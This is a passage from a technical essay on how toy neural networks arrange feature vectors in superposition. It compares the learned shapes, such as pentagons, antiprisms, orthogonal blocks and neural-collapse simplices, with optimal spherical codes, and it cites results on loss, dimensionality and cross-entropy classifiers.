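At n = 2d, the classification leaves only the cross polytope. It requires d groups, each with one more vector than the dimension of its span, in only d dimensions, so every group is an opposite pair. The cross polytope minimizes the loss and solves both the Thomson and Tammes problems. When Elhage and colleagues trained a model with six features in three dimensions, the octahedron was a strong attractor. The features came in two sets of three, with those in each set active together, and in the octahedron each feature was opposite one from the other set.

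Rankin's bound may also explain why dimensions per feature stuck at 1/2. Thirty dimensions can hold 60 unit vectors without positive overlap, but a 61st must overlap positively with at least one of them. At length 1 and zero bias, adding a fifth feature to a plane that holds two opposite pairs adds 0.95 to the loss, barely less than the 1 added by leaving it out.

This cost also differs from Coulomb energy in that it is not analytic at t = 0, where the second derivative of max(0, t)² jumps from 0 to 2. This is another reason why universal optimality does not carry over. The jump matters because good arrangements lie exactly on it. Alcala and colleagues show that in every zero-cost arrangement of d + 2 to 2d vectors, each vector is perpendicular to at least one other. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) ran into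 the same difficulty with the square, where the curvature of the loss depends on the direction of movement.

### What biases and lengths change

Pentagons and antiprisms have more than 2d vectors in d dimensions, so some vectors must overlap positively, and arranging them is a real packing problem. To solve it, the model can also lengthen its vectors and make its biases negative, neither of which the Thomson problem allows.

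Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss when every input has one active feature and the vector lengths and biases are free to vary. In two dimensions, they proved that regular polygons with 4 to 8 corners are critical points, where the gradient is zero. The best pentagon has vectors of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282. As a feature's value rises from 0 to 1, its neighbour's output stays at zero until the value passes 0.67, and it never exceeds 0.14. With unit vectors and no bias, it would reach 0.31. But the negative biases also make the model output zero for any feature value below about 0.21.

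These adjustments cut the pentagon's loss from 0.95 to 0.24, and only about 28% of the remaining loss comes from interference. The rest comes from error in reconstructing the active feature itself. An energy that depends only on the angles between points does not include this error.

Adjusting the vectors' lengths and the biases can change which shape is best. With six features in a plane, unit vectors and zero biases, a pentagon with one feature dropped has a loss of 1.95, a square with two dropped has a loss of 2, and a hexagon has a loss of 3. With the best lengths and biases, the hexagon's loss falls to 0.87 and the pentagon's to 1.24, while the square's stays at 2. The simplified loss behind the comparison with the Thomson problem therefore ranks the hexagon last when it should be first.

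A regular polygon solves both the Thomson and the Tammes problem in the plane for any number of points, but with larger numbers of features it is not always the best arrangement in the toy model. Under the formula of Chen and colleagues, eight features do slightly better as a heptagon with one feature dropped (2.75) than as an octagon (2.77). Chen and colleagues also checked regular polygons with 9 to 203 corners, excluding multiples of four, and found no solution to their equations for a critical point. They conjecture that none exists for larger numbers either.

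### Can a line at 3/8 identify an antiprism?

The square antiprism is the only shape on the list that is not universally optimal, so it offers the best chance of telling which optimum the model reached. Elhage and colleagues note that it is much less famous than the cube and is of interest mainly because of the Thomson problem. Their text gives its dimensionality but not its angles or heights.

Take eight unit vectors, four at height h forming a horizontal square and four at height −h forming another. Their squared projections add up to 8h² along the vertical axis and to 4(1 − h²) along any horizontal one. Each vector therefore has dimensionality

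D = 1 / (8h⁴ + 4(1 − h²)²)

The formula does not depend on how far one square is rotated relative to the other. At h² = 1/3 the frame is tight and D is exactly 3/8, whether the squares are aligned (a cube) or rotated by 45 degrees (an antiprism). Any two tetrahedra centred at the origin also give 3/8, even if they coincide and no readout could distinguish the two features at each vertex.

The table below compares the candidates. Its last two columns give the loss for inputs with one active feature. The first of these uses unit vectors and zero biases, and the second uses the shared vector length and shared bias that minimise Chen and colleagues' formula.

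| Arrangement | h² | Dimensionality | Smallest angle | Cost, length 1 and no bias | Cost, best length and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.333 | 0.375 | 70.5° | 2.67 | 0.50 |
| Tight antiprism | 0.333 | 0.375 | 70.5° | 2.08 | 0.45 |
| Thomson antiprism | 0.314 | 0.374 | 71.7° | 2.05 | 0.39 |
| Tammes antiprism | 0.261 | 0.366 | 74.9° | 2.18 | 0.31 |

The first three rows differ by at most 0.001 in dimensionality. A line at 3/8 cannot separate them, and only a sharp line could exclude the fourth. An antiprism does have a lower loss than a cube, so the label may well be right, but the position of the line doesn't support it.

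The bias affects which antiprism has the lowest loss. At length 1 and zero bias, the minimum is at h² ≈ 0.308, close to the Thomson height. But the loss there is 2.04, slightly more than the loss of 2 from keeping an octahedron and dropping two features, so under those assumptions an antiprism would have no reason to appear. When length and bias are free, the minimum moves to h² ≈ 0.269, with a smallest angle of 74.4 degrees and a dimensionality of 0.368. The loss is only about 1% higher for the Tammes antiprism, and nearly 30% higher for the Thomson antiprism. A negative bias removes small overlaps and leaves only the excess of the large ones, so the closest pairs account for most of the loss, much as they do in the Tammes problem.

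This calculation assumes that features are very rare and that all eight have the same length and bias. Denser data could shift the height. Anyone who retrains the model can test the prediction by reading the angles between neighbours within one square from W. These should be about 74 degrees if the loss is close to its minimum and about 72 degrees if the model has reproduced the Thomson solution.

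### Unequal features

The results so far are for features that are equally common. Elhage and colleagues also trained five features in two dimensions and varied how often one of them was active. When each feature was active on 5% of inputs, so that 90% of the non-empty inputs had exactly one active feature, the vectors formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more common pushed the other four vectors away from it, and making it rarer brought them closer. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon was replaced by two pairs of opposite vectors, with the fifth vector at zero. The losses of the two shapes cross at that point, so the solution jumps from one to the other.

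The formula for one active feature limits where the jump can happen. In a regular pentagon, inputs from each feature add 0.047 to the loss, multiplied by the feature's relative frequency. Dropping the fifth feature removes the other four features' contributions, about 0.19 in total, but adds a loss roughly equal to the fifth feature's relative frequency. The two opposite pairs therefore cannot have the lower loss until the fifth feature is nearly five times rarer than the rest. The jump probably happens later than that, because a distorted pentagon has a lower loss than a regular one.

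A network with moderately unequal features can be at its optimum without matching any entry in a table of spherical codes. Elhage and colleagues expect features in real networks to be unequal. The right comparison for such a network is the minimum of a weighted loss, which would have to be computed for each case.

### Why training often misses the best polygon

Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss to get clean pentagons. They found that gradient descent had much more difficulty with two hidden dimensions than with three. Five points that repel each other on a circle have no suboptimal arrangement in which gradient descent could get stuck, so the difficulty comes from the parts of the loss that the sphere problem leaves out.

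Chen and colleagues identified many of the points where gradient descent can stall. For six features in two dimensions, they list 18 families of these critical points, built on squares, pentagons and hexagons. In many of the families a feature is dead, meaning that its bias is so negative relative to the squared length of its vector that its output is zero on every input. Small changes to that vector or bias then do not change the loss, so gradient descent cannot revive the feature.

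Thirty training runs started from a square with a little noise added and used 1,000 training examples. About a quarter of them moved from one plateau of the loss to another. Some went from a square to a pentagon, but none was observed going from a pentagon to a hexagon. The average squared error is 0.0687 for the pentagon, or 0.0618 if the bias of the dropped feature settles at 1/12, and 0.0482 for the hexagon. The runs that reached a pentagon therefore ended with a loss 28% to 43% above that of the best known shape. The pentagon with a dead sixth feature is a local minimum with flat directions around it, and descent can leave only by drifting along them. Because all 30 runs began near a square, they do not measure how often training from an ordinary random start would miss the hexagon. Another 400 runs from more varied starting points stalled at the same set of loss values.

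With little data, the hexagon may not be the most likely solution. Chen and colleagues also sampled weights from the Bayesian posterior, which gives higher probability to weights that fit the training examples better. For N examples, the score of a shape is roughly N times its loss plus λ ln N plus a constant, and the shape with the lowest score dominates. The coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set. It is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, which has a sixth vector and bias that must also take exact values. At 600 examples, the hexagon's lower loss reduces its score by 12.3 relative to the pentagon's, but its larger λ adds 9.6 and the constant adds 2.8, so the two are about level. In the sampling experiments, the posterior favoured pentagons until the number of examples reached 600 to 700, even though the hexagon's loss is 30% lower.

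## Why toy models split into orthogonal blocks, and whether that is optimal

The networks in Elhage and colleagues' main experiment had 30 dimensions, but each shape formed by their feature vectors spanned only one, two or three. This is orthogonal splitting, or a tegum product in geometric terms. The space divides into mutually perpendicular blocks, and each feature vector lies inside one block. Features in different blocks don't interfere, but those in the same block have fewer dimensions in which to spread out.

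Elhage and colleagues suggested that solutions of the Thomson problem in higher dimensions may often split into orthogonal blocks, as the triangular bipyramid does. The 27 universally optimal points in six dimensions are a counterexample, since no two of them are perpendicular.

The comparison is closer for ten points in four dimensions. They can form two regular pentagons in perpendicular planes, or they can be the midpoints of the ten edges of a regular simplex with five corners, rescaled to length 1. Each midpoint has inner product 1/6 with six others and −2/3 with the other three. The pentagons have slightly less Coulomb energy, 31.44 against 31.45, but the midpoints have a much larger smallest angle, 80.4 degrees against 72. Whether a network should split into blocks therefore depends on how its loss penalizes overlaps.

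### How steeply the loss rises with overlap

Jermyn (2022), in *Toy Models and Tegum Products*, gave an argument for when splitting pays. Suppose that n features in d dimensions are divided equally among B perpendicular blocks, and that the loss is a sum over pairs of some function ℓ of their overlap. Only pairs in the same block contribute, and there are about n²/(2B) of them. If ε is the typical overlap in a block, then

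L ≈ n² ℓ(ε) / (2B)

More blocks mean fewer overlapping pairs but a larger ε. To estimate ε, Jermyn used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that many nearly perpendicular vectors fit into a space. In its simplest form, the lemma makes ε proportional to √(B ln(n/B)/d). If ℓ grows as ε^α and we ignore the slowly changing logarithm, the loss is proportional to B^(α/2 − 1). Adding blocks therefore lowers the loss when α < 2 and raises it when α > 2. A shallow loss favours many small blocks because it mainly penalises the number of overlaps, while a steep loss favours one large block because it mainly penalises the worst overlaps.

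The original post also gave a formula for the best number of blocks. A commenter, Aryan Bhatt, noticed that it gave more blocks as α increased, the opposite of the post's conclusion. Jermyn traced the problem to a cubic term missing from the lemma, which should read

ε²/2 − ε³/3 ≥ 4 ln(n/B) / (d/B)

Jermyn crossed out the formula and minimised the loss numerically for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions. For α up to 2, the loss was lowest with more than one block, and the best number of blocks fell as α rose. Slightly above 2, a single block became best.

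The correction restores the conclusion, but the calculation doesn't cover blocks as small as pentagons. At these sizes, the inequality has no solution for more than about 55 blocks, so the smallest blocks the calculation covers have about 180 dimensions and 1,800 features. The lemma also guarantees only that some arrangement is at least this good, and the best one may be much better.

Exact results exist when the loss is the sum of |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩|^α over pairs of unit vectors. Ehler and Okoudjou (2011), in *Minimization of the Probabilistic p-frame Potential*, proved that when n is a multiple of d and α is below 2, the minimiser is n/d copies of an orthonormal basis, up to signs. In Jermyn's example this means 10,000 one-dimensional blocks, each with ten features on the same line, whereas the numerical calculation allowed at most a few dozen blocks. At α = 2 the minimisers are exactly the tight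 frames, a result that *Frame Potentials and Orthogonal Vectors* (2019) credits to Benedetto and Fickus, so tight frames that split into orthogonal blocks have the same loss as those that don't.

With one more vector than dimensions, the block grows in stages as the loss steepens. *The minimizers of the p-frame potential* (2019) solves this case completely. Up to α ≈ 1.585, the best arrangement is an orthonormal basis with one vector repeated. Above that, it is a triangle in a plane, with all other vectors perpendicular to the plane and to each other. From α ≈ 1.71, a tetrahedron replaces the triangle, and the simplex keeps gaining dimensions until it spans the whole space, which happens before α reaches 2. This supports Jermyn's main idea that steeper losses favour larger blocks.

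Much is still unproved for other numbers of vectors. Glazyrin and Park (2019), in *Repeated minimizers of p-frame energies*, showed that repeating vectors of an orthonormal basis is also best for any n between d and 2d, over a range of α that starts at 1 and depends on n. They say the conjecture that this holds at α = 1 for every n has been settled only in the plane and in a few three-dimensional cases.

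The toy autoencoder's loss is close to the threshold. For one fully active feature and zero bias, a positive overlap t adds t² to the loss, so α is 2. A negative bias makes the loss steeper, because it removes all the interference from small overlaps but only part of the interference from large ones. At the pentagon's best length and bias, α is about 6 for the overlap between neighbours. Jermyn used this effect to explain why blocks had more dimensions when features were sparser, because sparse features make negative biases worthwhile and negative biases make the largest overlaps matter most. With dense features, many overlaps interfere at once, and Jermyn argued that the average overlap then matters more than the largest, which favours small blocks.

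### Nanda's objections

In the comments, Neel Nanda agreed that the choice depends on the loss. Spreading overlap over all pairs minimises the largest overlap, whereas dividing the features into blocks minimises the number of overlapping pairs. But Nanda questioned whether a network has to form blocks to get many perpendicular pairs. Jermyn at first thought it did. Nanda's counterexample was eight vectors in a plane at 45-degree steps, which include many perpendicular pairs but can't be split into orthogonal blocks. Two orthonormal bases at an arbitrary angle to each other are another possibility.

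Elhage and colleagues had found something similar in a network with 20 features in ten dimensions. The features came in two sets of ten, and those in a set were always active together. Each set formed a nearly orthogonal basis of the whole space, so perpendicular pairs were common among features that were active together, where they were most useful.

Jermyn replied that splitting n vectors into B equal blocks gives n²(1 − 1/B) ordered perpendicular pairs, while n/d overlapping orthonormal bases give only about nd. For 75 vectors in 30 dimensions, fifteen pentagons give 5,250 pairs and the bases give about 2,250.

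Nanda's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if perpendicular pairs are what matters, the best arrangement should put several vectors along each of d perpendicular directions, so blocks of two or three dimensions are strange. Turán's theorem confirms this. Since at most d vectors can be mutually perpendicular, the number of perpendicular pairs is largest when the vectors are divided as equally as possible among d perpendicular lines. For 75 vectors in 30 dimensions, this gives 5,430 ordered pairs, more than the pentagons have. But half the lines would then hold three unit vectors, at least two of which would coincide, and no readout could tell those two features apart. Counting perpendicular pairs can therefore explain why features form opposite pairs, but not why they form pentagons.

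### A model that prefers one large block

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a model in which the sign of an overlap doesn't matter. It has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², but has fewer neurons than inputs. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the model adds up the results. For independent inputs with mean zero and variance 1, the expected loss is

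(K − 1) Σ (|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩², with the second sum over i ≠ j

Here K is an input's kurtosis (its average fourth power), which rises as inputs become sparser. When K is 3 or below, each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. If an input is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values are uniform on an interval centred on zero, then K is 1.8/p, so features can share dimensions once p is below 0.6.

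Scherlis and colleagues rewrote this loss so that overlaps enter only through each feature's capacity, which is the same as its feature dimensionality. Two arrangements with the same lengths and capacities therefore have the same loss, even if their angles differ. They also proved that the capacities add up to d exactly when the features split into perpendicular blocks, each a tight frame. This includes the case of a single block covering the whole space.

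Splitting a large block into smaller ones gives features more freedom in length but less in how they share capacity. In one large block, capacity can be divided among features in any proportion, but each feature's squared length must be proportional to its capacity. With several blocks, the constant of proportionality can differ between blocks, but the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number of dimensions. At the optimum of the quadratic model, squared length is proportional to capacity anyway, so one large block has no drawback. Scherlis and colleagues found that their trained models always formed a single large block, apart from features that were ignored or had their own dimension. They suggested that the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues splits because it benefits from the extra freedom in length.

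This explanation works less well for features that are equally common and important. One large tight frame can give them all the same length, and scaling the frame can set that length to the value that minimises the loss. In the quadratic model, fifteen pentagons have the same loss as any other tight frame of 75 equally long vectors in 30 dimensions. Training probably ends in one large block because far more of these frames are unsplit than split. In the autoencoder, their losses differ because the ReLU discards negative overlap.

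### Seventy-five features in 30 dimensions

Fifteen pentagons in perpendicular planes hold 75 features in 30 dimensions. They form a tight frame, so each feature's squared overlaps with the others sum to 1.5, the lowest possible average. In a pentagon, 1.31 of this comes from the two vectors on the far side, whose inner products are −0.81, and only 0.19 from the two neighbours, at 0.309. With zero bias and one active feature, the ReLU zeroes the negative overlaps and so removes the 1.31. Small blocks can therefore help by making the large overlaps negative, which an argument based on steepness alone leaves out.

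The pentagons are not an optimal spherical code. There is a known set of 126 lines in 21 dimensions where unit vectors on any two lines have an absolute inner product of 0.2. Taking one unit vector from each of 75 of these lines gives a smallest angle of at least 78.5 degrees, compared with 72 for the pentagons, and uses only 21 of the 30 dimensions.

Each of those vectors overlaps all 74 others, so its squared overlaps add up to 2.96. If half of the overlaps are positive, interference is 1.48 per feature, nearly eight times as much as in the pentagons. Choosing the signs well would hardly help, because the squared length of the sum of all the vectors cannot be negative. At least 46% of the overlaps must therefore be positive, which makes interference at least 1.38 per feature. Random unit vectors in all 30 dimensions have less interference, at 1.23 per feature.

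A negative bias reverses the comparison, because all the positive overlaps among the lines equal 0.2 and a single bias can cancel the interference from all of them. With vectors of length 1.17 and biases of −0.275, no inactive feature responds to a single active one, whichever overlaps are positive. The only remaining error is in reconstructing the active feature. It is 0.032, on a scale where dropping a feature gives an error of 1. If half the overlaps are positive, the best length and bias reduce the error to 0.028, whereas the pentagons' error cannot go below 0.047.

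The table gives the average loss per feature for inputs with one active feature. The third row uses the edge midpoints described earlier, which also hold 2.5 features per dimension. Seven such blocks take up 28 dimensions, and a pentagon fills the last two.

| Arrangement of 75 features | Largest positive overlap | Loss, length 1 and no bias | Loss, best length and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen pentagons | 0.309 | 0.19 | 0.047 |
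| 75 of the 126 lines | 0.2 | about 1.5 | 0.028 |
| Seven blocks of ten in four dimensions, one pentagon | 0.167 in the blocks, 0.309 in the pentagon | 0.17 | 0.018 |
| Thirty opposite pairs, 15 features dropped | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Random vectors | about 0.59 | 1.23 | about 0.11 |

Pentagons are therefore not optimal for very rare features, with or without a bias. The four-dimensional blocks have 12% lower loss than pentagons at zero bias, and more than 60% lower loss at the best length and bias. But this better arrangement is still split into orthogonal blocks. Splitting would also improve the lines, since moving 18 of their features into the nine empty dimensions as opposite pairs would reduce their loss from 0.028 to about 0.021. The minimum loss for 75 features is unknown and may be lower than any of these values.

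Smaller blocks have an advantage when several features are active at once. Two active features share a block with probability 5% in the pentagons and 12% in the four-dimensional arrangement, while every pair interferes among the lines. Elhage and colleagues also suspected that the model avoids having many features interfere at once. Pentagons could therefore be better at moderate sparsity, although the table can't show at what sparsity the change would happen.

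Feature dimensionality cannot show which of the two split arrangements a network has learned, because it is 2/5 both for five vectors in a plane and for the ten midpoints in four dimensions. A graph connecting features that are not perpendicular would distinguish the two arrangements, since a pentagon appears as a group of five and the midpoints as a group of ten. Elhage and colleagues drew such graphs for a few of their models.

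### What the 3,200 runs establish

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained the same autoencoder 3,200 times with 1,024 equally important and equally rare features. They used 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions and 50 sparsity levels from 0 to 0.99, with two runs per combination. The feature dimensionalities added up to nearly d throughout, falling short most at high sparsity.

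They then proved what follows if the total is exactly d. Let F = WWᵀ, the sum of the outer products of all feature vectors, and let F⁺ be its inverse on the space they span. Feature i has dimensionality Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / (WᵢᵀFWᵢ) and leverage score ℓᵢ = WᵢᵀF⁺Wᵢ. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the square root of F times Wᵢ and the square root of F⁺ times Wᵢ, whose inner product is |Wᵢ|², gives

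|Wᵢ|⁴ ≤ (WᵢᵀFWᵢ)(WᵢᵀF⁺Wᵢ), and therefore Dᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ

Because the leverage scores add up to at most d, a total dimensionality of exactly d means that every Dᵢ equals ℓᵢ. Cauchy–Schwarz is then an equality, so the two vectors are parallel and FWᵢ = λWᵢ for some number λ. Each feature vector therefore lies in a single eigenspace of F. Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, and within each one the outer products of the feature vectors add up to λ times the identity, so those vectors form a tight frame. Scherlis and colleagues had already derived this structure for matrices that use all their capacity.

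The theorem doesn't imply that features split into small blocks. Fifteen equal pentagons all have the same eigenvalue, so they merge into one 30-dimensional eigenspace, and F is the same as for any other tight frame of 75 vectors of that length. A network that gives each of d features its own dimension and drops the rest also reaches a total of d, without any superposition.

Tightness also doesn't determine the shape inside a block. It comes closest for the simplex, because a tight frame of d + 1 equally long vectors in d dimensions must be a regular simplex, up to reversing some of the vectors. But with a ReLU, such reversals can change the interference cost. Reversing one vector of an equilateral triangle raises the cost at zero bias from 0 to 1, even though the frame stays tight and every dimensionality stays at 2/3. The formal result of Ivanov and colleagues rules this out by also requiring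 the Gram matrix to send the all-ones vector to zero, which means the feature vectors sum to zero. They acknowledge that tightness is not enough to determine other shapes, such as the cube and the square antiprism. They propose distinguishing these by the eigenspaces of each block's Gram matrix, which contain more information about the individual overlaps.

They give no random baseline for the total, but we can estimate one. For n random unit vectors in d dimensions, the dimensionalities add up to about n/(n + d − 1) of the limit, d. With 1,024 vectors, that is 98.6% in 16 dimensions and 67% in 512. A total near d is therefore weak evidence of structure in the narrowest networks and much stronger evidence in the widest.

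Ivanov and colleagues also analysed totals that fall short of d. A feature's relative shortfall, 1 − Dᵢ/ℓᵢ, is at most the square of the relative spread of the eigenvalues it mixes. If those eigenvalues range from 10% below to 10% above their midpoint, the feature loses at most 1% of its possible dimensionality. The total would still be within 1% of d even if every feature were spread that widely and there were no exact blocks.

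The approximation is worst at high sparsity, where a few features spread across many eigenspaces. High sparsity is also where a network benefits most from representing more than 2d features, which requires solving a real packing problem. Even at the highest sparsity in these runs, about ten of the 1,024 features were active on an average input, so the runs don't test the limit of one active feature, in which four-dimensional blocks beat pentagons.

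## Classifiers with more classes than dimensions

For rare features, the toy autoencoder's loss stops falling once vectors are 90 degrees apart. Image classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling beyond 90 degrees. Under certain assumptions, its minimum is provably an optimal spherical code.

The last layer of a classifier turns an activation vector h into one score per class, ⟨wₖ, h⟩ + bₖ, where wₖ is the weight vector of class k and bₖ is its bias. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With n classes, training has to place n weight vectors and n clusters of activations in the same d-dimensional space. The classes correspond to the features in the autoencoder, except that each input belongs to exactly one class.

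### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets with equally many examples per class. They used three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. Four things happened together, which they named neural collapse:

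- The activations of all examples in a class converged to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, converged to a regular simplex.
- The weight vectors converged to the class means, up to a common scale.
- The classifier's decision came down to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

In a regular simplex of n vectors, every pair has cosine −1/(n − 1), so with ten classes the angle between any two vectors is 96.4 degrees. The simplex fits in d dimensions only if n is at most d + 1.

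The evidence is that the individual cosines become equal, not that they average −1/(n − 1). Any n equally long vectors that add up to zero have that average, and subtracting the overall mean makes the class means add up to zero. Even equal cosines are less surprising in many dimensions. Ten random vectors in 512 dimensions, the usual width of ResNet18's last layer, have cosines within about 0.04 of −0.11 after centring. Chance does not explain why the examples gather at their class means or why the weights line up with those means.

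Neural collapse also can't show which optimum a network reaches, because the simplex is best by all four standards when there are exactly d + 1 vectors. Distinguishing the optima requires more than d + 1 classes.

### What cross-entropy rewards at low temperature

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, analysed that case for networks that keep all weight and activation vectors at length 1, a common choice when there are many classes. They left out the biases and divided the scores by a temperature τ. The loss for an example of class k is then

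log(1 + Σ exp(⟨wⱼ − wₖ, h⟩/τ)), summed over j ≠ k

An example's margin is the correct score minus the highest wrong score, before division by τ. At τ = 0.02, reducing the margin by 0.1 multiplies the corresponding term by e⁵, or about 148. As τ approaches zero, the example with the smallest margin dominates the total, and minimising the loss becomes the same as maximising the smallest margin. Raising the exponent s has the same effect on the energy of points on a sphere.

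Jiang and colleagues also treated the activations as free variables, as if the earlier layers could send any image to any point on the sphere. With the weight vectors fixed, the largest possible margin for class k is the distance from wₖ to the convex hull of the other weight vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them. They call an arrangement a softmax code if it maximizes the smallest of these distances. For four vectors in a plane, each corner of the square is at distance 1 from the triangle formed by the other three. In the fan, the best packing of four lines, the smallest distance is only 0.29.

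The Tammes problem uses the distance to the nearest single vector instead of the distance to the hull. Jiang and colleagues proved that the two problems have the same solutions in the plane (regular polygons) and for up to d + 1 vectors (simplices), and they conjecture that the solutions always agree. If θ is the angle between wₖ and its nearest neighbour, then setting h = wₖ gives a margin of 1 − cos θ, so the distance to the hull is at least that large. It remains open whether some other arrangement has a larger minimum hull distance than the Tammes solution.

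Eight vectors in three dimensions fit the conjecture, at least among square antiprisms. The Tammes antiprism has the largest hull distance of these, 0.739, compared with 0.734 for the Thomson antiprism and 0.667 for the cube. A classifier with eight classes and a very low temperature should therefore end up closer to the Tammes solution.

Some solutions contain rattlers, which are vectors with room to move. In a Tammes solution, a rattler is further from all its neighbours than the smallest distance in the arrangement. In a softmax code, its distance to the hull is larger than the minimum. Moving it slightly doesn't change the smallest margin, so in the limit τ → 0 the loss does not determine its position or make its activations collapse. Jiang and colleagues therefore proved the collapse of activations only for classes that are not rattlers. They took 182 Tammes solutions from a table by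 Henry Cohn, all in dimension d > 2 with more than 2d points, and 31 of these have rattlers. They also proved that when neither problem has rattlers, activations and weights coincide in every optimum if and only if the two problems have the same solutions.

### Margins in trained networks

To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet18, DenseNet121 and ResNeXt50 with narrow last layers:

| Dataset | Classes | Dimensions | Temperature |
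|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 10 | 0.1 |
| BUPT-CBFace-50 (faces) | 10,000 | 512 | 0.02 |

In all nine combinations, the smallest hull distance moved towards the optimum during training, while the activations collapsed and the weights aligned with them. On the face data, the final margin was larger at lower temperatures. Jiang and colleagues plot the margins as curves without giving numerical values. They computed the optimum with 5,000 steps of numerical optimisation, so it may not be the best possible arrangement.

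The curves also need a random baseline. The closest pair among 10,000 random unit vectors in 512 dimensions is about 76 degrees apart, so every hull distance is at least about 0.76. The best possible value lies between 0.94 and 1. The upper bound holds whenever n is larger than d + 1, and the lower bound comes from a classical error-correcting code, which gives 262,144 unit vectors in 511 dimensions with no cosine above 0.061. A face classifier with a margin of 0.8 would therefore look close to optimal but be hardly better than random vectors.

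The theory also doesn't determine which class gets which vector. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with a two-dimensional last layer on cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The optimal weights form a square, and in all five runs cats and dogs ended up on neighbouring corners. When they fixed the weights so that cats and dogs were opposite, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two assignments. All three assignments have the same margin, so the difference must come from the images, which the free-activation model doesn't include.

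### From d + 2 to 2d classes

Alcala and colleagues proved the conjecture for d + 2 to 2d classes. In this range, Rankin's bound says the smallest angle between two vectors is at most 90 degrees, so an arrangement is an optimal spherical code exactly when no two different vectors have a positive inner product. All the vectors other than wₖ then lie in the half-space facing away from wₖ, so the distance from wₖ to their convex hull is at least 1.

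The converse uses Radon's theorem, by which any d + 2 or more points can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. If the hulls intersect at the origin, then whichever vector is left out, the hull of the others contains the origin. If the left-out vector has a neighbour at an angle θ below 90 degrees, that hull also contains the segment from the origin to the neighbour. The vector is at most sin θ from this segment, so it is less than 1 from the hull. If the two groups' hulls intersect only elsewhere, some vector is again less than 1 from the hull of the others. The softmax codes are therefore exactly the optimal spherical codes. They have no rattlers, and in every optimum the activations equal the weights.

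As τ → 0, the minimum of the loss is thus provably an optimal spherical code. Most n in this range have many such codes, and their losses differ at positive temperatures. Alcala and colleagues set the activations equal to the weights, compared the codes' losses, and found that the code with the lowest loss always consists of n − d regular simplices in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Orthogonal splitting is therefore optimal here, at least among spherical codes.

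For five classes in three dimensions, the only option is the triangular bipyramid, which consists of a triangle and an opposite pair, so it has the lowest loss at every temperature. In the toy autoencoder with very rare features, the bipyramid had a higher loss than an octahedron with one corner missing, because two features active together partly cancel when the angle between them is obtuse. A classifier's input has only one class, so this cancellation doesn't occur and obtuse angles still lower the loss.

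### Six classes in four dimensions

The smallest case in which temperature matters has six classes in four dimensions. The six class vectors can form two perpendicular simplices that together span the space, either as two triangles or as a tetrahedron and a pair of opposite vectors. The table compares both arrangements with six random vectors, again with activations equal to weights.

| Measure | Two triangles | Tetrahedron and pair | Random vectors |
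|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 90° | 90° | about 35° |
| Perpendicular pairs | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total squared overlap (minimum 3) | 3 | 3.33 | 7.5 |
| Coulomb energy | 9.828 | 9.831 | 12.73 |
| Cross-entropy at τ = 1 | 0.9361 | 0.9373 | about 1.11 |
| Cross-entropy at τ = 0.2 | 0.0211 | 0.0203 | about 0.26 |

The two triangles have a lower loss than the tetrahedron with the pair at τ = 1, but a higher loss at τ = 0.2. The order changes at τ ≈ 0.51.

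At low temperature, a wrong class contributes exp(cos θ/τ), where θ is the angle between its vector and the correct one. This term is 1 for a perpendicular pair and nearly 0 for an obtuse one, so the loss is roughly proportional to the number of perpendicular pairs. The triangles have nine perpendicular pairs (3 × 3), and the tetrahedron with the pair has eight (4 × 2).

At high temperature the exponentials are nearly linear. The first-order term is smallest when the vectors sum to zero, as they do in both arrangements, and the next term is proportional to the total squared overlap. The triangles reach the Welch minimum of 3 for this total because they form a tight frame. They are also the only tight frame of six unit vectors in four dimensions that sums to zero, so in the high-temperature limit they have a lower loss than every other arrangement, including those that aren't spherical codes.

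Lowering the temperature alone thus changes the standard that the optimal code meets from evenness to separation. Alcala and colleagues proved the same pattern for every n from d + 2 to 2d. Below some temperature, the best code is one large simplex with opposite pairs, and above some higher temperature, it is a set of simplices whose sizes differ by at most one.

Jiang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.02 and 0.1 in their experiments, both well below 0.51. But at τ = 0.1 the loss is 0.000137 for the triangles and 0.000124 for the tetrahedron with the pair. This difference is too small to steer gradient descent strongly toward the tetrahedron with the pair, so a trained network with six classes could end up with either arrangement.

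### When the assumptions fail

The proofs assume fixed lengths, free activations, equally common classes and training until the loss is at its minimum.

Even spacing depends on fixing the vectors' lengths. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with a two-dimensional last layer on 30 classes. When they held all vectors at length 1, the weights and class means were evenly spaced around the circle. When they instead used weight decay, which penalises large weights but lets lengths vary, the vectors had unequal lengths and uneven angles. The same happened when they optimised free activations with weight decay and no network, so the cause is the loss, not the architecture. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a standard classifier with more than d + 1 classes to form a spherical code.

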